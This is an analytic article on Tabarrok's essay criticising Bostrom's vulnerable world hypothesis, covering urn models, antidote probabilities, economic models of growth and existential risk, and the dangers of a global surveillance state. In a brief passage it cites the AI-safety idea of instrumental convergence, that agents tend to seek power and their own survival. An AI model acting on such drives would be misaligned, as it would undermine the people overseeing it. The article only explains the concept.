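# Maxwell Tabarrok's "Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World" and its case against Bostrom's remedies

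## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis and the occasion for the essay (2018 to 2022)

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that broad, fast and decentralized technological progress can lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. He also argues that a worldwide surveillance state built to contain dangerous inventions would probably raise that risk. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had offered a new reason to want stronger surveillance and global government, which was that some future invention might wreck civilization without them.

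Bostrom worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He circulated the argument as a working paper in 2018 and published it in the journal *Global Policy* in November 2019.

### The urn and the hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been gray (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that ...". Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than wise policy.

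Bostrom uses nuclear weapons to show what he means by luck. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead found that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass were enough. Szilard could not have explained the danger to colleagues without spreading the secret. If governments had banned nuclear physics, the expelled physicists would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. Scientists abroad would have discovered the method themselves. Governments could have seized glass and batteries, but never all of them. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would have destroyed many cities. In his optimistic version, there is no electricity, cities are abandoned, and people are summarily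 executed for possessing the wrong materials.

From this he builds the hypothesis. If technology keeps developing, then "a set of capabilities will at some point be attained" under which the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely, unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which Bostrom takes to be the present one, has three features:

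1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
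3. Actors have widely differing motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of humanity, and world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold well below extinction. He wants to know when the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, and people might accept a great deal of surveillance to prevent something short of extinction. He also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that concerns existential catastrophe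 only. Tabarrok argues about existential risk, so he and Bostrom are not always discussing the same harms. For example, a war that killed a fifth of humanity would count as devastation for Bostrom, but humanity might recover from it.

The window of vulnerability opens when a dangerous technology arrives and closes when people can afford adequate protection. Tabarrok calls a technology that provides this protection an antidote. If no protection is possible, the window never closes.

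Bostrom admits that the urn is a crude model. Inventors often have some idea of what they are about to find, so he suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their color. Some inventions lead to others, as if elastic bands joined the balls, and many hands reach into the urn at once. He uses "technology" in the widest sense, to include institutional designs and ideologies as well as machines. Tabarrok later uses all of these refinements.

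### Four types of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is the model case of a Type-1 vulnerability, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual brings about devastation. A technology that is harder to use can still qualify if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, most cities would probably survive, and the case might not qualify. It would qualify if the same team could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual and cannot be deterred. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

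In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike", a hypothetical Cold War in which navies could easily track missile submarines and nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond. Neither superpower could then have relied on its ability to retaliate. Whichever side struck first would have come through relatively unscathed, and each would have known that the other knew it.

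Type-2b covers cases where many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than in reality, and current emission trends would lead to 15 or 20 degrees of warming rather than about three.

A Type-0 vulnerability is a case of bad luck. Even well-coordinated people would go ahead with the technology because they would wrongly think the benefits were worth the risk. Bostrom imagines a high-energy physics experiment that converts ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists' analysis puts the chance at practically nothing, but an analysis can contain a mistake. American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two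 lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute.

### Why policing and global governance

The hypothesis predicts devastation if technology keeps developing and the three features persist, so the possible remedies are to restrict technological development or to change one of the features. Bostrom considers all four options and thinks that restricting technology and reducing the diversity of people's motives have limited promise.

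Stopping invention everywhere is hardly realistic, and it would amount to permanent stagnation, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. He prefers differential development, in which people slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that protection comes first. For instance, he would have researchers avoid work on laser isotope separation, since it could make uranium enrichment easier. But this approach mostly delays the danger, and delay is not enough if attack still beats defense at technological maturity, the state in which capabilities are close to their feasible maximum.

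Changing people's motives does even less against Type-1 dangers. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many destructive people a given black ball would require. It might take one, or hundreds, or many thousands, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. A halving covers only 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans three to six orders, it matters in just 5 to 10 percent of cases. Changing motives does little more against Type-2b dangers. Suppose a harmful practice saves each person who adopts it a fraction X of annual income, and civilization falls if half the world adopts it. Bostrom suspects that an X below 1 percent might be tempting enough. Doubling people's resistance to temptation, from 1 percent to 2 percent, would help only if the gain lay between those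 figures. He is more hopeful about Type-2a, where changing the motives of a few governments could matter a lot.

Narrower measures can also fail. Censorship does not stop someone else from making the same discovery, and even if one laboratory is careful, another may not be. Controls on materials fail when the materials are as common as glass and batteries, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

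The remaining remedies are two kinds of governance. Extremely effective preventive policing would let states stop individuals and small groups before they act, as a Type-1 vulnerability requires. It would not stop a state from launching a first strike or make states agree on emissions. For those problems, Bostrom looks to a global authority able to compel governments. Some dangers would need both. Bostrom's example is a biological black ball that could kill billions through a single malicious use. In that case, he writes, "it would be unacceptable if even a single state fails" to set up continuous surveillance and control of its citizens, or another mechanism that works as reliably. Tabarrok quotes the line as a response to black balls in general, and commenters accused him of misreading the paper on this and other points.

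Bostrom thinks that with both capacities in place, the world could withstand most vulnerabilities and safely keep inventing. He does not require the global authority to be democratic, or even multilateral. Under his hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

Bostrom does not count protective technology as a general route to safety, even though it can close a vulnerability and promoting it is half of differential development. Tabarrok's first argument starts from this point.

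### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive surveillance with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software passes the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors.

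The sketch includes safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts and can withhold faces and names until investigators need them, and both machines and people check the officers for abuse. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name deliberately, as a reminder of the full range of ways such a system could be used. He also mentions a partial version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear the tag. At about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP.

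Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build the surveillance system if states waited until a black ball came into view. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain how to kill millions with it the next, whereas a reliable system would take many years to build. States could instead build the capacity in advance and leave most of it unused. He concedes that this means "turnkey totalitarianism", with a risk that somebody uses the system to impose totalitarian rule. To reduce that risk, he suggests, among other things, requiring several independent parties to give permission before the system operates, though he leaves open how likely this is to be achieved in practice. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic. He writes that even a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for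 general protection against Type-1 threats.

### How much Bostrom claims

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis "an open question", but adds that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He concludes that the argument gives a pro tanto reason, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, for stronger surveillance, preventive policing and global governance. He does not conclude that the world should build the panopticon. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. It supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilization. The practical first steps he suggests are much milder, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories and better tracking of key materials.

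Bostrom says a fair amount about the downsides of his two remedies, though midway through the paper he promises to say "almost nothing" about them because they are well known. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority hunt down dissenters, and make everyone else bland and guarded. A world government would be a single point of failure, and if a pernicious ideology captured it, it could be "game over for political progress". In the notes he grants that either remedy might make civilization more vulnerable. He even considers that AI police and robot workers could make it feasible for rulers to kill much of their own population, though he expects that the same technology would often weaken their motive. Bostrom therefore already raises mass killing by the state and ideological capture, two of the dangers that Tabarrok stresses most, but he never weighs them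 against the protection he hopes to gain.

The paper is more cautious in some parts than in others. In the policy summary at the top, Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with inventions that let anyone cause mass destruction "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Someone who reads that page and the panopticon passage could easily think Bostrom's recommendation is firmer than it is in the conclusion.

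### The essay and the contest

Tabarrok took the paper as a challenge to what he calls Enlightenment values: political liberty, technological progress, and the belief that liberty promotes progress. He sets aside the ordinary objections to a surveillance state, which he thinks are already clear, and argues only about existential risk. He explained in the comments that people who worry about existential risk tend to let it override everything else, so an appeal to the humane side of liberalism would not move them. He also named an essay by the mathematician John von Neumann as an inspiration. Von Neumann had concluded that progress has no cure and that safety lies in day-to-day judgment, an answer Tabarrok found unsatisfying.

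Tabarrok writes the blog *Maximum Progress*. In his Roots of Progress Institute profile, *Max Tabarrok*, he says he grew up among economists and bloggers and began writing online in college. He is now a PhD candidate in economics, according to Harvard University's *Maxwell Tabarrok* page.

Tabarrok published the essay on 18 July 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In June, Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad (2022) had announced the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, which offered $100,000 in prizes for criticism, funded by the FTX Future Fund's regranting program. Red teaming means looking for the strongest reasonable case against an idea. Judges would consider how far a piece had changed their minds about something important. Writers could enter a Forum post by adding a tag to it by 1 September. Fin Moorhouse,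 one of the three organizers, was a researcher at Bostrom's institute.

Tabarrok's essay does not mention the contest. He told a commenter that he had not explicitly called the essay red teaming, though he had meant it as a critical response and not a neutral survey. The judges awarded $120,000 to 31 of the contest's 341 submissions, and Tabarrok's essay is not on the prize list.

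## The argument that wide and fast progress lowers risk (July 2022)

In the first half of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok argues that a free society can invent protection against its own dangerous inventions, and is more likely to do so in time if many people invent many things quickly. He thinks no statistical analysis can show whether Bostrom's urn holds a black ball until someone draws one or the urn is empty, so he considers both cases.

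Tabarrok argues that if there are no black balls, the usual arguments for progress and liberty become stronger, because inventions have greatly improved human life on average and no later catastrophe will outweigh those gains. People could still object that progress harms the environment or increases inequality.

Tabarrok's longer argument assumes only that black balls exist. This matches Bostrom's first, loose statement of the vulnerable world hypothesis, that the urn contains at least one black ball, but it is weaker than his precise version. If antidotes usually arrived in time in a world without strong policing or global governance, devastation would not be extremely likely by default, and the precise version would be false. Tabarrok presents his argument as what follows if the hypothesis is true, but it makes more sense as an argument that accepts the loose version and casts doubt on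 the precise one.

### The premises

In the simplest version of the urn, every draw is random and independent of the draws before it. Tabarrok rejects this version because no invention could then make another one safer. In his version, draws are still random, so inventors cannot tell a ball's color before they draw it, but one ball can change the color of another. For example, easy nuclear weapons would not have been a black ball if a defense against nuclear explosions had come first.

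He also assumes that technological maturity is desirable and stable, even if reaching it is dangerous. On this view, people who discovered every possible technology at once would be safe, and only some orders of discovery are dangerous. Finally, he assumes that each black ball has a different antidote, a pairing mathematicians call an injective function.

Tabarrok gives several examples of antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or genetic changes to the immune system could defeat bioterrorism without surveillance of laboratories. Advanced materials could make buildings resistant to explosions. Easy nuclear energy could power vehicles that let people live far apart, so each bomb would kill fewer of them. He also counts wealth as an antidote, since richer societies can afford more safety.

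### The two-ball urn

Tabarrok's limiting case is an urn with one black ball and one white ball that is its antidote. If nobody draws, humanity carries on at its present level, worth 1 per century, until a natural disaster ends it after N centuries, for a total value of N. If people draw the balls one after the other, the black ball has an even chance of coming first and killing everyone. Otherwise they reach maturity, where Tabarrok conservatively assumes that life is still worth only 1 per century. Drawing therefore has an expected value of ½ per century, and its expected total passes N after 2N centuries.

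*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural hazards have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. At exactly that rate, the stagnant world would last 870,000 years on average before a natural hazard ended it, and drawing would give a longer expected future only if the mature civilization lasted more than 1.74 million years. Someone who cared mainly about the next thousand years would leave both balls in the urn. But permanent stagnation already counts as an existential catastrophe, so by that measure drawing replaces a certain catastrophe with an even chance of avoiding one.

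The comparison is between drawing from the urn and never drawing, so it gives no reason to draw quickly. Tabarrok's case for drawing quickly depends on his arguments about width and speed.

### Wide progress

Tabarrok uses "wide progress" to mean many people reaching into the urn at once. In the two-ball case, drawing both balls together eliminates the danger. With more balls, the antidote can come out before the black ball or in the same handful, and larger handfuls make it more likely that the two come out together.

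Tabarrok puts no numbers on this, but a made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose an urn holds n balls, including one black ball and its antidote, and people empty it k balls at a time. The chance that the two balls fall in the same handful is (k−1)/(n−1). Otherwise either is equally likely to come first, so the chance that the black ball comes first is

(n−k) / (2(n−1)).

With 100 balls, the chance is 50 percent for single draws, 45 percent for handfuls of 10 and 25 percent for handfuls of 50. Tabarrok is right that drawing more balls at once helps, but the benefit is large only when each handful is a large share of the urn. If the urn held 500 million balls and people drew a million at once, the chance would still be 49.9 percent.

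The odds of survival get much worse with several black balls. Suppose there are ten pairs, people draw one ball at a time, and drawing any pair in the wrong order is fatal. The chance of survival is then ½ to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024. Drawing the 100 balls in two handfuls of 50 raises that chance to about 1 in 18.

Tabarrok could strengthen his argument by relaxing the premise that each black ball has its own antidote. If a single antidote worked against all ten black balls, people drawing one ball at a time would have a 1 in 11 chance of drawing it before any black ball and surviving. If each black ball had nine antidotes, any one of which was enough, the chance of survival would be 35 percent. So the argument is strongest if protective technologies are general-purpose, or if there are many ways to counter each danger. Tabarrok does say that dangers can have a range of antidotes, but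 he never works out how much his argument depends on this.

All these figures assume that the draws favour neither dangers nor antidotes. In a lecture on the Australian Treasury's website, *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the speaker argues that they favour dangers, because dangerous capabilities bring profits or strategic advantage to whoever develops them, while much of the benefit of defensive work goes to rivals and future generations. If this bias made the black ball come first in two pairs out of three, the chance of surviving ten pairs drawn one ball at a time would fall to 1 in 59,049.

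### Fast progress and the deployment lag

Speed matters when a black ball does not kill at once and people have some time to find the antidote. Tabarrok observes that acceleration brings distant inventions forward by more years than near ones. If a danger would arrive in year 10 and its antidote in year 30, doubling the speed of progress moves them to years 5 and 15, which shortens the window of vulnerability from 20 years to 10. An antidote that would have come before the danger still does. Tabarrok's own example is terraforming, which might let a small group wreck a planet's atmosphere. If it usually comes before the technology to settle other planets, faster progress shortens the time in which everyone lives on one vulnerable planet.

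In a long critical comment under the essay, a reader disputed the inference that discovering protective technologies makes people safer. People can discover a protective technology, such as a way to settle other planets, well before they have deployed it widely, and somebody may use a dangerous one in the meantime. The commenter suspected that dangerous technologies often have the advantage, because one use in one place may be enough to cause a catastrophe, whereas protection may have to work everywhere all the time. But far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one, and the commenter was unsure which consideration would matter more.

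If the objection holds, faster progress shortens the window of danger by less. Suppose an antidote takes ten years to deploy, however quickly people discover it, while the danger takes no time to deploy. In the example above, protection then arrives in year 40 at normal speed and year 25 at double speed. The window shrinks from 30 years to 20, a reduction of a third instead of a half, and even faster progress cannot bring it below ten years.

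Acceleration can also create a window of vulnerability that slower progress would have avoided. Say people discover the antidote in year 10 and finish deploying it in year 20, four years before the danger arrives. At double speed, they discover it in year 5 and the danger arrives in year 12, but deployment still takes ten years, so they are exposed until year 15. Tabarrok's claim that early antidotes stay early is true of their discovery, but they may not be deployed in time to protect people.

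Dangerous technologies can have deployment lags too. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, a commentary on economic models of the subject, points out that ideas in research papers do no direct damage until somebody implements them. If both lags were ten years, they would cancel out and doubling the speed would halve the window again. The effect of speed therefore depends on whether protection takes longer to deploy than the danger does, and whether that extra time shrinks as technology improves. Some of the extra time probably doesn't shrink. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on how fast to scale up risky technologies, lists legal rules and economic policies among the safeguards that take time to put in place, and allows for harms that become harder to mitigate once a technology is widely used.

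Tabarrok replied to the commenter that the outcome depends on relative costs. Against a virus that costs $5 per infection, an antidote might have to be a vaccine at $1 a dose or a mask at 50 cents. He proposed defining an antidote as a technology powerful and cheap enough to counter the black ball if people draw both at the same time, and said that the premise holds under this definition.

That premise does hold, because it is now part of the definition. But the definition makes the other premise, that every black ball has an antidote, harder to satisfy. A cheap technology can still be slow to deploy. A one-dollar vaccine that takes a year to make and distribute would not be an antidote, in this sense, to a virus that crosses the world in two months. Some of the technologies on Tabarrok's list might therefore not qualify.

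### Does every black ball have an antidote?

Tabarrok offers two reasons to think so. The first is that white balls far outnumber black ones. He estimates at most about 1 black ball for every 500 million white ones, and finds it almost certain that each black ball could be matched with a white one. But a large number of white balls does not show that any of them protects against a particular danger. Bostrom considers it possible that no technology can protect against nuclear weapons. If so, an invention that made them easy to build would leave the world permanently vulnerable, however many useful things people went on to invent.

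The other reason is that maturity is stable. If people are safe once they have every technology, then some of those technologies must counter each danger. The inference is valid, but it assumes that maturity is stable. The commenter asked readers to imagine that all eight billion people discovered every possible technology the next day, and asked whether they would feel confident about 2023. Tabarrok answered that this was a matter of opinion. He could not refute someone who believed that some technology was incompatible with civilization in every context, though he did not believe it himself.

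In an appendix, Tabarrok concedes that nobody can say with confidence whether maturity is stable, and that the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilizations, may be a reason to doubt it. He adds that if maturity is unstable, humanity has less future to lose, so existential risk matters less. That may be a reason to enjoy the benefits of progress while they last, but it doesn't support the claim that progress lowers the risk.

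Bostrom counts institutional designs as technologies, so the full urn contains systems of policing and world government along with vaccines and strong buildings. This makes the premise easier to believe but less useful to Tabarrok, because a mature world might be safe because of those systems. Every black ball would then have an antidote, but for some the only antidote would be the surveillance that Tabarrok wants to avoid. He recognizes part of this problem, writing that if Bostrom's plan did protect against every black ball, gambling on unconstrained progress would not be worth it. The first half of the essay therefore relies on the second, in which he argues that the plan would not work.

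### The estimate from past inventions

In the appendix, Tabarrok also asks how rare black balls must be, given that nobody has drawn one. He counts at least 100 million patents and 120 million scientific papers, and guesses that all inventions and ideas easily exceed 500 million. This gives him 2,200 to 10,000 groups of 100,000 draws. If each group had a 99 percent chance of being safe, the chance of getting through 2,200 groups would be 0.99 to the power 2,200, or 0.000000025 percent. Tabarrok prints a figure a hundred times smaller, apparently because he added a percent sign without converting the fraction, but this does not affect his point. For humanity's survival so far to be more likely than not, each group must have had at least a 0.9997 probability of being safe if there were 2,200 groups, or 0.99993 if there were 10,000.

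He then imagines a world 200 years from now that produces 3 billion inventions a year, or 30,000 groups. If the chance of surviving each group is 0.99993, the chance of surviving a single year is about 12 percent. With a chance of 0.9997 per group, it would be about 0.01 percent.

The 12 percent figure is less informative than it looks, because it reflects little more than the ratio of future draws to past ones at the highest risk Tabarrok thinks compatible with history. He chose the level of risk at which 10,000 groups have an even chance of being safe, so three times as many groups have a chance of one half cubed, or 12.5 percent. He notices that people who reached the year 2200 would have seen billions more safe inventions and would estimate a lower risk, and he is not sure how to resolve the inconsistency.

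Tabarrok's calculation also treats the draws as independent, an assumption he rejects in the main text, so it leaves out antidotes. He assumes that the risk per invention has not risen over time and admits that this may be wrong. There is also a selection effect, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. All observers therefore see a history without one, however dangerous their urn. The record is better evidence about disasters that leave survivors, including those that would still meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Tabarrok makes a related point with the example of a farm turkey, which is most confident of its safety just before slaughter.

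### When faster growth lowers risk in an economic model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a conclusion close to Tabarrok's without pairing each danger with an antidote. In their simplest model, the hazard rate δ, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, depends only on the level of technology A. The probability of long-run survival is e to the power −X, where X is the hazard rate added up over all future time. It can also be added up over levels of technology:

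X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

Here dA/dt is the speed of progress. Faster progress means less time at each level, so doubling the speed throughout halves X. For instance, a hazard of 0.1 percent a year for a century gives a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe. If people passed through the same levels in 50 years, the chance would be 4.9 percent.

This works only if later technology becomes safe enough for X to be finite, which corresponds to Tabarrok's stable maturity. If X is infinite, catastrophe is eventually certain, and a temporary acceleration does not prevent it. Stagnation also makes catastrophe certain, because the world stays forever at a level where the hazard is above zero.

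The argument also requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard rate is the technology level multiplied by a safety factor that falls as 1/(1+t)², however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1+t, X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows as (1+t) to the power 1.5, X is infinite and the chance is zero. This is a mathematical form of the deployment objection, because faster invention increases the danger without speeding up the safeguards.

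The simple model gives no reason to expect later technology to be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner supply one by adding a planner who can give up consumption to buy safety. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so the planner spends more on safety. The hazard rate first rises and then falls, like pollution in some models of economic development. Long-run survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer and safety measures can outpace the dangers of new technology. In an illustrative simulation with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year today, the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent, and a sudden leap ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points.

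So far the danger comes from technologies that already exist, which economists call state risk. Bostrom's urn is closer to transition risk, the danger of inventing new ones, for which Trammell and Aschenbrenner find no general answer. In their model, the hazard rate rises with the speed of invention raised to the power ζ. If ζ is 1, each experiment is equally dangerous no matter when it happens, and acceleration doesn't change the total risk. Acceleration lowers the risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. Once the planner has begun to pay for safety, this threshold rises to 1 + β/(γ−1), where β measures how strongly safety measures reduce the hazard and γ, which must exceed 1, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. One reason is that some precautions, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, cover many experiments at once, unlike protective equipment that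 every laboratory must buy for itself.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised *Existential Risk and Growth*, describe the growth rate that minimizes risk as "typically positive" and say it "may easily be high". In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes from the revision, they explain that this rate can be finite when faster growth lowers state risk but raises transition risk. These findings support Tabarrok's case against stagnation, but they weaken his suggestion that windows of vulnerability will keep shrinking if people keep increasing the pace, because total risk could begin to rise past some speed.

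Slowing down can also lower risk if people use the time to build protection. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI laboratory that first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path while still giving spare capacity to safety. In a scenario that relies on forecasters' judgments, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. In Gan's model, protection keeps accumulating while dangerous development is delayed, whereas Tabarrok's model speeds up or slows down everything together.

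Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their paper is not an argument against regulation. Growth lowers risk in their model partly because "it hastens the day when regulation is severe". They also assume that the planner chooses the best policy, and acknowledge that others consider real policy far from optimal. Tabarrok expects governments to regulate badly, so he cannot rely on this part of their result. He can still argue that faster progress shortens the time people are exposed to each danger, if protection speeds up as much as the dangers do.

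## The argument that a global surveillance state would raise risk (July 2022)

In the second half of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state would protect people poorly against black balls and would itself be a grave danger.

A little algebra shows how much he has to prove. Say that without such a state, black balls would cause an existential catastrophe with probability v. The state would remove a share r of that risk and add a risk t of its own. Ignoring overlaps, building it makes people less safe if

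t > r × v.

If v is 10 percent and the state would remove four-fifths of that risk (r), it does net harm only if its own risk (t) is above 8 percent. If v is 50 percent, the threshold rises to 40 percent. Tabarrok doesn't put numbers on these quantities, but he argues that t is large because states kill, cling to power and build weapons, and that r is small because governments often fail to use their powers well. In the comments, he wrote that a panopticon would probably do more harm than good even if people knew that a black ball was coming. In that case v is close to 1, and a state that removed half the danger would have to carry a risk of its own above 50 percent to do net harm.

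### The dispute over what Bostrom proposed

Several commenters thought Tabarrok was attacking a plan that Bostrom had never endorsed. One of them, Zach, objected to the essay's statement that for Bostrom even a small credence in the hypothesis requires surveilling and controlling everyone on earth. Bostrom says this only about his biological black ball. Zach also denied that Bostrom offers surveillance as a "one-size-fits-all antidote", and thought Tabarrok kept treating Bostrom's analysis as advice.

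Tabarrok admitted that he "got a little sloppy" with his language. In his defense, he pointed to places where he does call the argument pro tanto and to the firm wording of the policy summary at the top of the paper. He thought it hard to deny that Bostrom recommends the panopticon if preventing existential risk is all that matters.

Zach's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. Bostrom grants in his notes that either remedy could make civilization more vulnerable, so he leaves open whether to adopt them, even for someone who cares only about existential risk. Tabarrok also describes a harsher panopticon than Bostrom does. In Tabarrok's version, armed police imprison or kill the culprit at any sign of dangerous research, whereas Bostrom has people arrested or otherwise penalized if they ignore repeated warnings while wearing the monitoring device. Tabarrok quotes a passage about locking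 people up on a 1 percent suspicion as if it were part of the same scheme, but Bostrom says frightened governments might try this if they had no universal monitoring.

Bostrom is partly responsible for the confusion. The reader who raised the deployment objection to the first half of the essay agreed that Tabarrok overstates Bostrom's position, but thought Bostrom should have been clearer, since many people had the same impression. Another commenter downvoted the essay because they feared it would mislead people, though they admitted they hadn't read the paper recently.

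Tabarrok also gives a single world state two jobs that Bostrom separates. In Bostrom's paper, states watch their own citizens, and a global authority settles the gravest disputes between states. A commenter pointed out that strong global governance of particular domains could exist without a global government. This point weakens the essay's case against global governance in general, but less so for the biological black ball, where an authority able to compel every country would raise many of Tabarrok's worries.

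Zach also objected to the claim that vaccines or better protective equipment could replace surveillance. A Type-1 black ball, by definition, devastates civilization by default and is available to many people. Zach argued that assuming such a technology therefore means assuming that protective equipment won't be enough, and that something like mass surveillance has to stop attackers before they act. Tabarrok answered that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient, unless the definition trivially makes it necessary.

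Zach and Tabarrok seem to be describing different stages. When a Type-1 vulnerability first appears, adequate protection is not in place, and Zach is right that people then need some way to stop attacks. But the vulnerability ends once protection becomes affordable, so Tabarrok is right that surveillance is not the only way out. Which point matters more depends on how long people would have to wait for protection. Tabarrok also claims that surveillance is not sufficient, which depends on how he expects a surveillance state to behave.

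### The record of mass killing

Tabarrok begins with history, writing that states caused the only man-made events to come close to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. By his figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's people, and the Thirty Years' War killed nearly half the population of the Holy Roman Empire. The Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 percent of Cambodians, and Communist China and the Soviet Union together probably killed more than 100 million people.

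Some of these figures are death counts and others are shares of one region's population, while Bostrom's threshold is 15 percent of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people today. The 100 million deaths in China and the Soviet Union are a twelfth of that number and about 4 percent of the world's population in 1950. The Holy Roman Empire held only a few percent of humanity in the seventeenth century, so half its people would have been roughly 2 percent. A fifth of Cambodia's population was fewer than 2 million people, less than 0.05 percent of the world. Only the Mongol figure is near the threshold, and Tabarrok acknowledges that none of the cases reaches it.

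The national percentages are still relevant, because everyone would live inside the borders of a world state. A world government that killed the same share of its subjects as the Khmer Rouge did would kill 1.6 billion people. Tabarrok's evidence is best read as a warning about what the worst governments have done to the people under their control. It doesn't show how often a world government would be that bad.

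The Mongol case is harder to use because it was a war of conquest, and Tabarrok grants that a global state would at least nominally prevent wars between states. But he expects that creating such a state would take conquest, and Bostrom does not rule this out, since a dominant superpower would be enough for his purposes. The Mongol case is therefore better evidence that creating a global state would be dangerous than that life under one would be.

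The record also concerns devastation, and humanity recovered from each of these events. Tabarrok writes in his conclusion that past genocides approach Bostrom's definition of existential risk, but they actually approach Bostrom's definition of devastation. To show that a surveillance state threatens humanity's whole future, Tabarrok needs a reason to think the damage would be permanent.

### Staying in power

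He finds that reason in instrumental convergence, an idea from AI safety. Agents with very different goals tend to want some of the same things, such as power and their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. Tabarrok applies this to governments, arguing that even rulers who sincerely wanted to protect humanity from dangerous inventions would first have to stay in charge, so they would hunt down dissenters. He thinks at least 15 percent of the population would probably strongly resent and resist such control, so executing dissenters could be a catastrophe by itself. Rulers would also find it useful to blame unpopular groups for a stagnant economy.

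The 15 percent figure is a guess, and it matches Bostrom's threshold only if the rulers kill nearly everyone who resists. A government that can see and hear everybody could usually arrest the organizers and frighten the rest instead.

One commenter doubted that a surveillance state would have any reason to kill dissenters. The commenter assumed that a state would build the panopticon only once it had immensely powerful AI, when dissenters would pose no threat and there would be so much wealth that rulers would not need scapegoats. Tabarrok replied that Bostrom assumes no such AI and mentions AI only briefly, as a tool for analyzing recordings. He added that the commenter was in effect claiming that everything would be fine if an aligned superintelligence ran the world, which is almost true by definition and doesn't help people decide whether to give present governments more power. An AI that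 faithfully served a powerful state might still not serve humanity.

Tabarrok is right about the paper's main text but not about its note on AI police. The commenter's scenario offers little reassurance, though, because rulers whom nobody can threaten also can't be removed. Very powerful AI might make a massacre less likely but a permanent tyranny more likely, which could be worse overall if existential risk is the only concern.

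Tabarrok's argument about stagnation bears more directly on existential risk. He observes that feudal dynasties in Europe lasted for centuries while power stayed with landholders bound to them by custom, religion and family. When merchants and industrialists grew rich, they demanded political influence, which had to come at the landholders' expense. Rulers who wanted to stay in control would therefore suppress any invention that might shift the balance of power, along with the dangerous ones. Humanity might avoid killing itself but remain poor until a natural disaster wiped it out, which would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own standard.

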